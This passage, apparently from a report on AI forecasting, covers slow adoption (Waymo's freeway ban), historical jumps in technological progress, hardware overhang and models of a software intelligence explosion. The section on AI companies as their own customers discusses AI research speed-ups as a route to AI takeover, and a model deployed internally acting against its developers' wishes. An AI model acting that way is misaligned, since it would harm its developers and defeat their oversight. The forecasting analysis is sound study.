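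Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Changes Waymo made after similar incidents in May hadn't solved the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

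Rare situations take a long time to deal with because a company meets them so seldom. Suppose a certain failure happens on average once every 100 million miles. The chance of driving 300 million miles without seeing it is

$$e^{-300/100} \approx 5\%$$

So to be 95% confident that that failure is rarer than this, a company needs to drive about 300 million miles without it, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. If the company changes the software, the earlier miles become weaker evidence. Simulated driving helps only with situations someone has thought to simulate.

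Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with AlphaZero, which learned to play board games in hours because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Waymo's withdrawal supports their view that reliability, and the public's tolerance of failure, can hold back a technology that already performs better than people on average. It also shows how much notice slow adoption can give, because regulators, passengers and competitors can watch each expansion and retreat. An AI that makes the same proportion of mistakes may still spread quickly in work that people can easily check or undo, such as software, where a programmer can reject bad code before anyone runs it.

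### AI companies as their own customers

The main objection to relying on slow adoption is that an AI company can use its own systems without waiting for anyone else. It trains the model, builds the scaffold and employs the users. Much of its work is writing code and running experiments, which computers can partly check, and most failed experiments waste computing power without endangering anyone. The company needs no permit like Waymo's to give its researchers a new assistant, and can do so before releasing the model. Its workforce is also small, so AI could spread through it while most hospitals were still running trials.

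In an evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR named AI that speeds up AI research as one of two main developments that could lead to an AI takeover. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found that such a speed-up had probably begun. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers how much progress one company could make in the first year after AI fully automates its research, and that year could begin without hospitals or banks adopting anything.

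Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so its role in research should grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later summary of their position, they also argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, even if it learns to improve itself. Society could then still control the effects by controlling deployment.

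Their second reply works well for economic benefits, which slow adoption can delay even when capability grows quickly, but less well for risks, because using a model inside the company that built it is also a kind of deployment. A model that writes the company's code and runs its experiments already has access to valuable software and many chips. If it acted against its developers' wishes, it could do serious damage before it had any outside customers.

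Rapid progress inside AI companies would also make adoption a misleading measure of AI progress. If hospitals take ten years to introduce AI while models improve greatly every year, the systems people see in use will be far behind the best ones. Someone who judges progress by the local hospital would greatly overestimate the time left. The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would also keep growing, so an organisation that reorganised around AI late could change much more abruptly than one that had started early.

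Outside adoption still affects capability because investors will eventually want customers to pay for the new chips and data centres. If businesses adopt AI slowly, developers may have to postpone larger training runs. That would slow them down a lot if each improvement requires a bigger data centre, but much less if their AI researchers can keep finding better software for the chips they already have.

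## What past technologies show about last ingredients and sudden jumps

Electric motors took decades to change factories, but some technologies have improved greatly in a single step. AI Impacts collected examples to help judge how likely such a step is in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. Ten events each brought more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have.

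### How AI Impacts measured the jumps

For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving, usually assuming either a fixed gain or a fixed percentage each year. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress, but five of those years have actually passed, so the jump is worth

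$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95 \text{ years}$$

The subtraction can hide a jump caused by a last ingredient. If a missing part holds up all progress for a century, and a century's worth then arrives at once, the method records no jump, though people alive at the time would certainly notice one.

A researcher then judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past, because a new record can easily be far ahead of a trend that was already uneven. The ten events passed this test: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt (about 2650 BC), the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge in New York (1931), the atomic bomb (1945), the intercontinental missile (1957) and a ceramic superconductor (1987). Five other events caused clear jumps of 10 to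 100 years.

Some of the ten don't seem to have been held up by a missing ingredient. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The gun's shells rose 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but they were small, and the gun could reliably hit only a target the size of a city. Grace suggests that gunmakers could have built one earlier but had no good reason to. These jumps came from a decision to spend money, and an AI developer could decide to do the same on a training run.

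### Why 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, of which 12, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The share for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered about 90 suggestions from friends and readers, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. However, 32% isn't a strict upper bound, because they examined some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

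A second estimate, from the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, is much lower. The post covers 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had big jumps. It assumes that a third of those would hold up under closer study, in which case four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' standard. A commenter who described how AI Impacts had selected its cases thought even this might be too high.

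Both shares refer to a technology's whole recorded history, whereas forecasters want to know about the few years in which AI approaches the transformative level. AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance in any given decade. But 1.4% of new records were such jumps. If AI systems set 20 records on some measure in a decade, the chance of at least one such jump would be

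$$1 - 0.986^{20} \approx 25\%$$

The two answers differ so much because some historical trends went decades or centuries between records, while AI developers can set several in a year. It isn't obvious which unit suits AI better. The way the trends were selected also inflates both figures.

Jumps were also more common in trends for product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't the main purpose of the work. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years in each feature trend and 0.7 in each of the others. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to improve something. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, image recognition (AlexNet's field) and computer chess, had a jump of ten years or more.

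### The atomic bomb

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, but he knew of no reaction that would make such a bomb work. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, until five years later (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*).

Other leading physicists thought the prospect remote. Ernest Rutherford called hopes of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine" that same year, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official American history. Experimenters were firing positively charged particles at nuclei, which repel them, and only about one in a million hit a nucleus. In 1934 Enrico Fermi tried neutrons, which have no charge, and split uranium without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann recognised that uranium had split in their own experiment just before Christmas 1938.

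Their discovery changed which ingredient was missing. Uranium also released neutrons when it split, usually two at a time, so a chain reaction now looked possible. But by March 1940 physicists had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. To build a bomb, a government would have to separate enough uranium-235 or use reactors to make plutonium, an artificial element that also splits.

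Most of the remaining work was industrial. Fermi's group started the first reactor on December 2, 1942, using 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, according to *The Manhattan Project – Its Story*. President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants later that month. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* dates the start of uranium-235 production to 1944. The first bomb test took place on July 16, 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

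The United States could pay for separation plants in 1943, but no amount of spending could have guaranteed the discovery of fission in 1935. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90% of that went to building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

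Warning times for the bomb varied greatly. Szilard had almost 12 years, and physicists who followed the discovery of fission had up to six and a half. Roosevelt had five years and nine months from October 1939, when an adviser briefed him on a letter Albert Einstein had written with Szilard's help. Most of the public had no warning before the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945.

Early warning produced neither agreement nor quick action. Fermi at first called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't appear to be why the American programme later sped up. This conclusion comes from a case study by Grace, summarised in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety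 organisation.

Szilard also tried to control who received the warning by secretly patenting the chain reaction in 1934 and later persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results. This secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI, its publication led several governments to start weapons programmes. The information that gave governments time to prepare therefore also encouraged them to build the bomb.

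The atomic bomb was a huge advance in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added about 11 doublings. At the earlier rate, those would have taken some 5,600 years. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress, and its other ways of extending the trend give more than 3,000.

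Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, attributes this jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, with no other source in between. Yudkowsky's example of a uranium pile illustrates a different point, the sudden change within a single pile. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger between 1938 and 1945, each year would have brought roughly 1,000 years of progress at the old rate. A surplus of other ingredients can't explain much of the jump, because the new source of energy was far more powerful than the old one.

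First versions of new technologies are usually almost useless, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022). The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Weak first versions give outsiders time to react. Korzekwa regards the atomic bomb as an exception, because its makers had to work quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa thinks a government AI project with a budget of billions of dollars might similarly produce a first version that is already very dangerous or strategically valuable.

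### Crossing the Atlantic by aeroplane and by missile

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. The fastest ocean liner was averaging that speed by 1909, so if the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the shortest non-stop crossing was about 1,600 miles.

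Aeroplanes became much faster over the next 16 years, but this had no effect on the transatlantic record because none of them could fly far enough:

$$\text{record speed} = \begin{cases} \text{ship speed} & \text{if aircraft range} < 1{,}600 \text{ miles} \\ \text{aircraft speed} & \text{if aircraft range} \geq 1{,}600 \text{ miles} \end{cases}$$

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that this jump in crossing speed equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Range was the last ingredient. Planes had become faster than ships before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their extra speed had built up as an overhang.

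Aircraft speed in general rose much more smoothly. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in the airspeed record, in 1956. Someone who knew how quickly aircraft speed and range were growing could therefore have predicted the Atlantic jump. The *Daily Mail* had also offered a large prize for the flight, and several teams were openly preparing for it. But someone who looked only at crossing times would have been surprised by the sudden drop after about 80 years of gradual improvement by liners.

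The flight was also a weak first version of transatlantic air travel. According to Korzekwa, designers had to prioritize range over features such as the ability to carry weapons, and the aeroplane crash-landed in Ireland. The flight did not immediately give passengers a practical alternative to an ocean liner.

The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only a short part of the flight, and then it coasts like a thrown stone. To go farther, it has to start faster. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance

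$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where *v* is its speed when the engines stop and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, or about 2.57 million metres, it needs a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{9.8 \times 2{,}570{,}000} \approx 5{,}000 \text{ metres a second}$$

At that angle, the missile travels horizontally at about 3,500 metres a second, or just under 7,000 knots. Aeroplanes of the time crossed the ocean at a few hundred knots, so the first missile to cross it had to break the record for crossing speed by a very large margin.

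AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7's average speed at roughly 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years. The researchers weren't sure of the speed, but they were confident that the jump exceeded a century. For the jump to be smaller than that, the missile's horizontal speed would have to have been less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

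Rockets had been faster than aeroplanes since Germany's V-2, which reached a height of 85 kilometres in 1942, but they took another 15 years to reach intercontinental range. Grace thinks that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. US Air Force leaders saw the potential of intercontinental missiles in the 1940s, but said they would supplement aeroplanes rather than replace them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*.

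Both forecasts would have been possible because people knew how far apart the continents were. With AI, evaluators can watch a model's error rate fall for years without knowing how low it must go before companies can leave the model to run a laboratory or factory alone. In that case, a steady trend is a much weaker guide to when the jump will come.

### A superconductor that theory seemed to rule out

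A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, physicists found materials that raised the record temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year. The leading theory, published in 1957, seemed to set a limit of about 30 kelvin.

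In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin. A related ceramic reached 93 kelvin the following year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures the second improvement as a jump of 140 years:

$$\frac{93 - 35}{0.41} - 1 \approx 140 \text{ years}$$

The last ingredient was the idea of looking among oxides, which seemed unlikely candidates. Most researchers had been studying metal alloys, but Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who found the 1986 material, had concentrated on oxides since 1983. Laboratories had been able to cool and test materials since 1911, but it isn't clear when chemists could first have made these ceramics, so it is hard to say how long everything else had been ready.

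This case most resembles the argument that AI is waiting for an insight. People extending the old trend would not have foreseen the jump, and the accepted theory would have encouraged them to dismiss the possibility. The 1986 discovery, which beat the supposed limit by only a little, gave specialists about a year's notice. A crude version came first, as Christiano would expect, but the much better one followed so quickly that people outside the field had little time to respond.

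Progress also stayed faster after the jump, at about 5.7 kelvin a year. This seems to be common. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is a warning of faster progress to come.

### Powered flight and penicillin

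Which ingredient of powered flight came last depends on how one defines the ingredients. For Wilbur and Orville Wright, the engine came last by date. They had learned to control a glider by 1902, and when manufacturers wouldn't supply a light engine, their mechanic built one in about six weeks. But control was probably the scarcer ingredient. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley had a much more powerful engine, and his aircraft still crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, so power alone clearly wasn't enough.

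AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of this first step, because it needs at least two earlier records and no earlier aeroplane had flown. People who followed gliding experiments could see that someone might soon succeed. The first flights had little practical effect, and aeroplanes needed many more improvements before they could compete with ships.

Penicillin took longer to develop. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and Korzekwa attributes a delay of about ten years largely to scepticism and disagreement over its chemical and medical properties. Fleming insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain pursued it as an injected medicine anyway, and in 1940 Florey showed that it protected mice from deadly bacteria.

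Production then became the obstacle. In February 1941, doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to a policeman with a severe infection, but they didn't have enough to save him. In June 1942, the United States had enough of its own penicillin to treat ten patients. After researchers in Illinois found a better way to grow the mould, American factories made 2.3 million doses in time for the invasion of Normandy in 1944.

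This enormous growth in supply caused no obvious sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, which doctors soon treated mainly with penicillin. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds that the largest departure from the American trend equaled only five years of progress. It came around 1940, before penicillin was available, so something else must have caused it.

The older syphilis treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be poisonous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days. Its main advantage was that most patients could finish the treatment, so comparing cure rates only among patients who finished would miss much of the improvement. Penicillin also treats other infections, and deaths from those might show a different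 pattern.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What came last | How long other ingredients had waited | Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress | Who could see it coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Control or a light engine | Unclear | No earlier trend | People following glider experiments |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | Range | Aircraft speed, up to 16 years | 351 | Anyone following aircraft range and speed |
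| Penicillin, early 1940s | Mass production | The discovery, about 15 years | None found for syphilis | Medical researchers, though many doubted it |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Separated uranium and plutonium | The chain reaction idea, 12 years; fission, six and a half | About 7,000 in power per kilogram | Physicists and some governments |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Rocket range | Rockets faster than aeroplanes, about 15 years | About 500 | Anyone following rocket speeds |
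| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | An unexpected kind of material | Unclear | 140 | Specialists, for about a year |

A longer wait didn't reliably produce a bigger jump. Penicillin was discovered about 15 years before it was mass-produced, and AI Impacts found no large jump in the measures it examined. The wait for fission was less than half as long, yet the bomb caused the largest jump in the table. Whether the waiting ingredient improved in the meantime probably matters more. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while they lacked range, so more speed became usable once they had it, whereas penicillin didn't become a better medicine while it sat in the laboratory.

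Computer chips are more like the aeroplanes, since they improve while developers look for a better algorithm. Recorded text is closer to the mould. People add to it, but its usefulness doesn't double every few years while developers lack an algorithm that can make full use of it. Estimating an overhang therefore requires knowing how fast each waiting ingredient is improving as well as how long it has waited.

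Six cases can't establish a rule, especially when four of them come from a list of large jumps. They also leave out technologies that still lack a necessary part or that people abandoned before it arrived. The labels are debatable too. "Range" covers better engines, lighter aircraft and room for fuel, so a historian could describe the 1919 flight as a gradual improvement in several ingredients rather than the arrival of one.

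### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The size of the jump from the first working transatlantic telegraph cable depends on the length of the message. In 1858, a ship took about nine days to carry a message across the ocean, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a short message, AI Impacts calculates that the cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But for anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was still faster. The cable also failed after about a month, and there wasn't another working cable until 1866.

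Measuring jumps in years also makes them look largest where progress had been slow. The 1919 flight's fourfold gain in speed counts as 351 years because ships had been getting faster so gradually. In a trend that doubles every year, a fourfold gain counts as only two years of progress. At the twelvefold annual growth in effective compute mentioned earlier, ten years of progress is an increase of

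$$12^{10} \approx 62 \text{ billion-fold}$$

AI could therefore advance faster than governments can respond without coming near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The lack of ten-year jumps in image recognition and chess makes a break in the trend seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the trend is slow enough to manage.

The most disputed choice of measure concerns the atomic bomb, whose advance over earlier explosives seemed to disappear when AI Impacts compared cost instead of weight. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920. The bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 to build for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs made by then.

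These figures are rough. The $16,800 relies on a pilot's remark that one bomb cost about $25 million at the time, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Better figures could well make the atomic bomb look cheaper by comparison, but the available ones don't show a clear improvement in cost.

Critics object that cost is the wrong measure. They argue that the bomb changed military strategy because nuclear reactions release roughly a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, so a single aeroplane could destroy a city. They add that anyone who tries enough measures and time periods can find a smooth trend behind almost any invention. In their view, a physicist would have learned far more about the bomb by comparing the energy in atomic nuclei with the energy in chemical bonds than by studying the history of explosives.

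AI Impacts looked at cost because economic arguments for gradual progress predict smooth improvement in value for money much more strongly than in power per kilogram. The bomb may not be a counterexample to that narrower prediction. But a government preparing for war needed to know what one enemy aircraft could do, and it could have learned almost nothing about that from a chart of cost per ton. A government that tracks only the price of AI work could likewise fail to anticipate the first system that can do something no number of cheaper systems can.

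## How large the overhang would be and whether it could be used

Nobody can measure an overhang before the last ingredient arrives, because its size depends on how much computing power the finished system needs. Researchers have instead simulated the arrival, run new software on old computers, and modelled what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Their answers range from no surplus to enough computing power to run billions of copies of the system.

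### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

Sandberg's 2014 simulation generated 100,000 possible histories of brain emulation and recorded which technology arrived last in each. A project needed enough computing power at a price it could afford, a machine able to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The program drew each of these inputs at random:

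| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Detail that an emulation needs | Usually the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, sometimes a coarser or finer level |
| Budget for computers | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Price of computing | Curves that follow past prices and eventually level off |
| Start of serious research | Any time in the next 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
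| Time to work out the neuroscience | Much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Hardware came last in 56% of the histories, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in 32%, neuroscience in 51% and scanning in 17%. When Sandberg assumed steady exponential growth instead of curves that level off, hardware generally came last. The most likely last ingredient depended heavily on the choice of price data and growth curve.

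Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on arrival, because at roughly that price an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. If hardware comes last, the project's whole budget only just pays for one emulation. A million dollars therefore buys

$$\frac{\$1 \text{ million}}{\text{budget}} = 0.001 \text{ to } 1 \text{ emulation}$$

There is no such limit when neuroscience or scanning comes last. Half of the histories had fewer than 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter had several billion or more, and the top tenth had at least 10¹⁶.

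The most extreme figures aren't believable. In the most optimistic 5% of the price curves, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer that stores each bit in a single atom. Even at that limit, a computer that fast would weigh three billion tonnes, and a dollar would have to buy all of it.

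A shortage of electricity could also stop people from using the surplus. In most histories an emulation needed far more power than a human brain, and in some it needed more than the world's electricity production. But this was mainly a problem when emulation came early and hardware was the last ingredient, and those histories had little surplus anyway. When neuroscience came late, computers had usually become efficient enough to run emulations on very little power.

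The simulation fits poorly with Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument that an early arrival would be gradual and a late one sudden. In the simulation, arrival tended to be earlier when neuroscience or scanning came last than when hardware did. This follows partly from the simulation's assumptions, because research always starts within 30 years, while some of the hardware curves barely reach the requirement before they level off. Shulman and Sandberg also treated software as the main uncertainty, whereas the simulation includes a wide range of estimates for how much computing power a brain needs. If a crude emulation is good enough, computers are ready early and neuroscience comes last, so the arrival can be both early and sudden.

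Sandberg describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses", so the percentages are weak evidence about which technology will come last. The simulation is more useful for showing how much the size of the overhang depends on which one that is.

### New chess programs on old computers

The overhang can be measured in chess, because ratings show how strong a program is and anyone can slow a modern program down. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used fairly simple software and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), tested how little hardware better software would have needed to play as well.

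Hippke ran 10,000 matches that pitted Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Stockfish played at Kasparov's level on a computer that performed only 68 million instructions a second. The 100-megahertz 486, a desktop chip that went on sale in 1994, performs about 70 million, so with the right program an ordinary desktop computer could have played as well as the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates the overhang at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

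The test kept the computer's memory constant, although a real 1994 desktop had much less. The gap shrank on even older machines, because no program can do much on a very slow computer. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network as today's leading AI systems do, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach the same level on a 1990s chip. Some older machines might not have been able to run its network.

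No one in 1994 could have used this overhang either. A desktop from that year could have run Stockfish, but developing it took years of work on far faster computers. Its developers use these to play new versions against old ones and keep the changes that improve it.

Christiano asked for the reverse test, running an old program on new hardware. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of an earlier era, but modern Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that it was better but not by how much. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish.

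A good desktop chip was about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013, but the older program needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. The faster chip alone closed 30% to 50% of the gap in strength, depending on which ratings one uses. Hippke tested only games in which each side had about 30 seconds or less, so that share might differ in longer games.

### Curves of equal performance

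These results show that hardware and software can partly replace each other. One can draw this as a curve, with computing power on one axis and software efficiency on the other, so that every point on the curve gives the same performance. If a program that is twice as efficient always needs half as much computing power, the curve is

$$A \times H = \text{constant}$$

where *A* is the efficiency of the software and *H* is the computing power. The 2013 version of Stockfish with 32 units of computing power and the 2021 version with one unit lie on the same curve.

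The curve can't continue forever in either direction. No program plays like a champion on a pocket calculator, and a program that chooses its moves at random gains nothing from a faster computer.

This matters for the latest-date model because a surplus of hardware tends not to build up where developers can use hardware to make up for poor software. Suppose a system needs *A* × *H* = 1,000, and software efficiency (*A*) is 10. A developer can build the system as soon as 100 units of computing power (*H*) are available, without waiting for better software to make 10 units sufficient. The system then uses all 100 units, leaving no surplus. IBM did much the same in 1997, when it made up for Deep Blue's simple software with hundreds of special chips.

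A large overhang in training hardware therefore requires either a missing ingredient that more chips can't replace, such as an insight, or developers who don't think it's worth buying enough chips. This makes it hard to argue both that AI improves smoothly with scale and that there will be a huge surplus of training hardware. Smooth improvement would still leave an overhang from the copies of a model that its training cluster can run once training ends.

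### Improvements that work only at large scale

The formula *A* × *H* also assumes that better software helps small and large systems equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a source of the estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, found little sign of improvements that help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption directly and reached a different conclusion.

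They started with a small transformer and swapped its newer components for older ones, one at a time. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, while the 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If this trend holds up to the size of 2023 training runs, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain.

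A second change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale these two changes supply most of it:

$$\frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log 3{,}360} \approx 88\%$$

For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the whole gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold.

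The 88% figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to the far larger training runs of 2023. LSTMs might do better if people spent years learning how to scale them, as they did with transformers. The study also includes no experiments on better data and covers only the period before reasoning models. Even so, the two changes supplied most of the gain when the researchers varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that some improvements matter more at large scale than for the exact share.

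Someone who finds the next such improvement when enormous clusters exist will gain far more from it than someone who finds it when computers are small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the gain in ability from better algorithms could grow substantially with the computing budget. The jump would then be larger than the 2024 study's model implies.

But such an improvement is also harder to find. An idea that gives a several-hundredfold gain on a large cluster may look unremarkable in a small test, or even make the results worse. Researchers may have to try many unpromising ideas on expensive hardware to find the one that works. That favours companies with large clusters, and much of the hardware that seems to be available for a new idea is already being used to search for one. Byrnes's brain-like method, which could train on about ten chips, would have to be an exception.

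If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, H) \times H$$

With 100 units of computing power, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 10,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Real improvements are unlikely to stop so abruptly, but AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still find many ideas they can't yet use.

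The usual measure of algorithmic progress can hide this problem. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train ever larger transformers of one modern design, efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when each model is compared with an LSTM. When each is compared with an ordinary transformer, the advantage stays constant at twofold, so there is no progress. Part of the threefold annual gain that forecasters credit to algorithms may therefore come from bigger computers. If so, a forecast that holds chips fixed but keeps the threefold gain would overstate the speed of progress.

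### Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers could also create a surplus after the first capable system arrives, through the software intelligence explosion that Forethought modelled. Each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but each is also harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Eth and Davidson capture this balance in one number, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software counts as having doubled when the chips deliver as much useful AI labour as twice as many copies would. If *r* is 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes equally long. Compared with the doubling before it, each one takes

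$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long. The report supposes, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Ten doublings then increase the available AI labour about a thousandfold:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 6 months |
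| 3 | 37% shorter | Under 3 months |

Much of the debate is about whether *r* is above or below 1, since that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. When *r* is close to 1, though, the difference takes a long time to matter. With an *r* of 0.99, ten doublings take a little over 10 months, and with 1.07 they take about eight. The initial speed matters more. Eth and Davidson estimated that human researchers were doubling software efficiency about every six months. If automation did not shorten that first doubling, every time in the table would be six times as long.

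They estimated *r* by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. The estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to about 4 for algorithms in general, with 1.4 for image recognition. The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. Their best guess for AI was between 1 and 4. They had adjusted this range upward because the efficiency data mostly leave out better scaffolds and new abilities, and the size of the adjustment is a judgement. They also expect *r* to fall eventually, because there is a limit to how much better software can get on a fixed set of chips.

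### The ceiling on research without more chips

So far the calculation treats research as if it needed only labour. AI researchers also run experiments, and experiments use chips. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, by Davidson, examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *H* is computing power and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and *H* stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 2 to the power of −1/ρ.

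Suppose a company automates its research and gets 1,000 times as much labour, but no new chips. With ρ at −0.2, the pace becomes

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000^{-0.2}\right)^{-5} \approx 10$$

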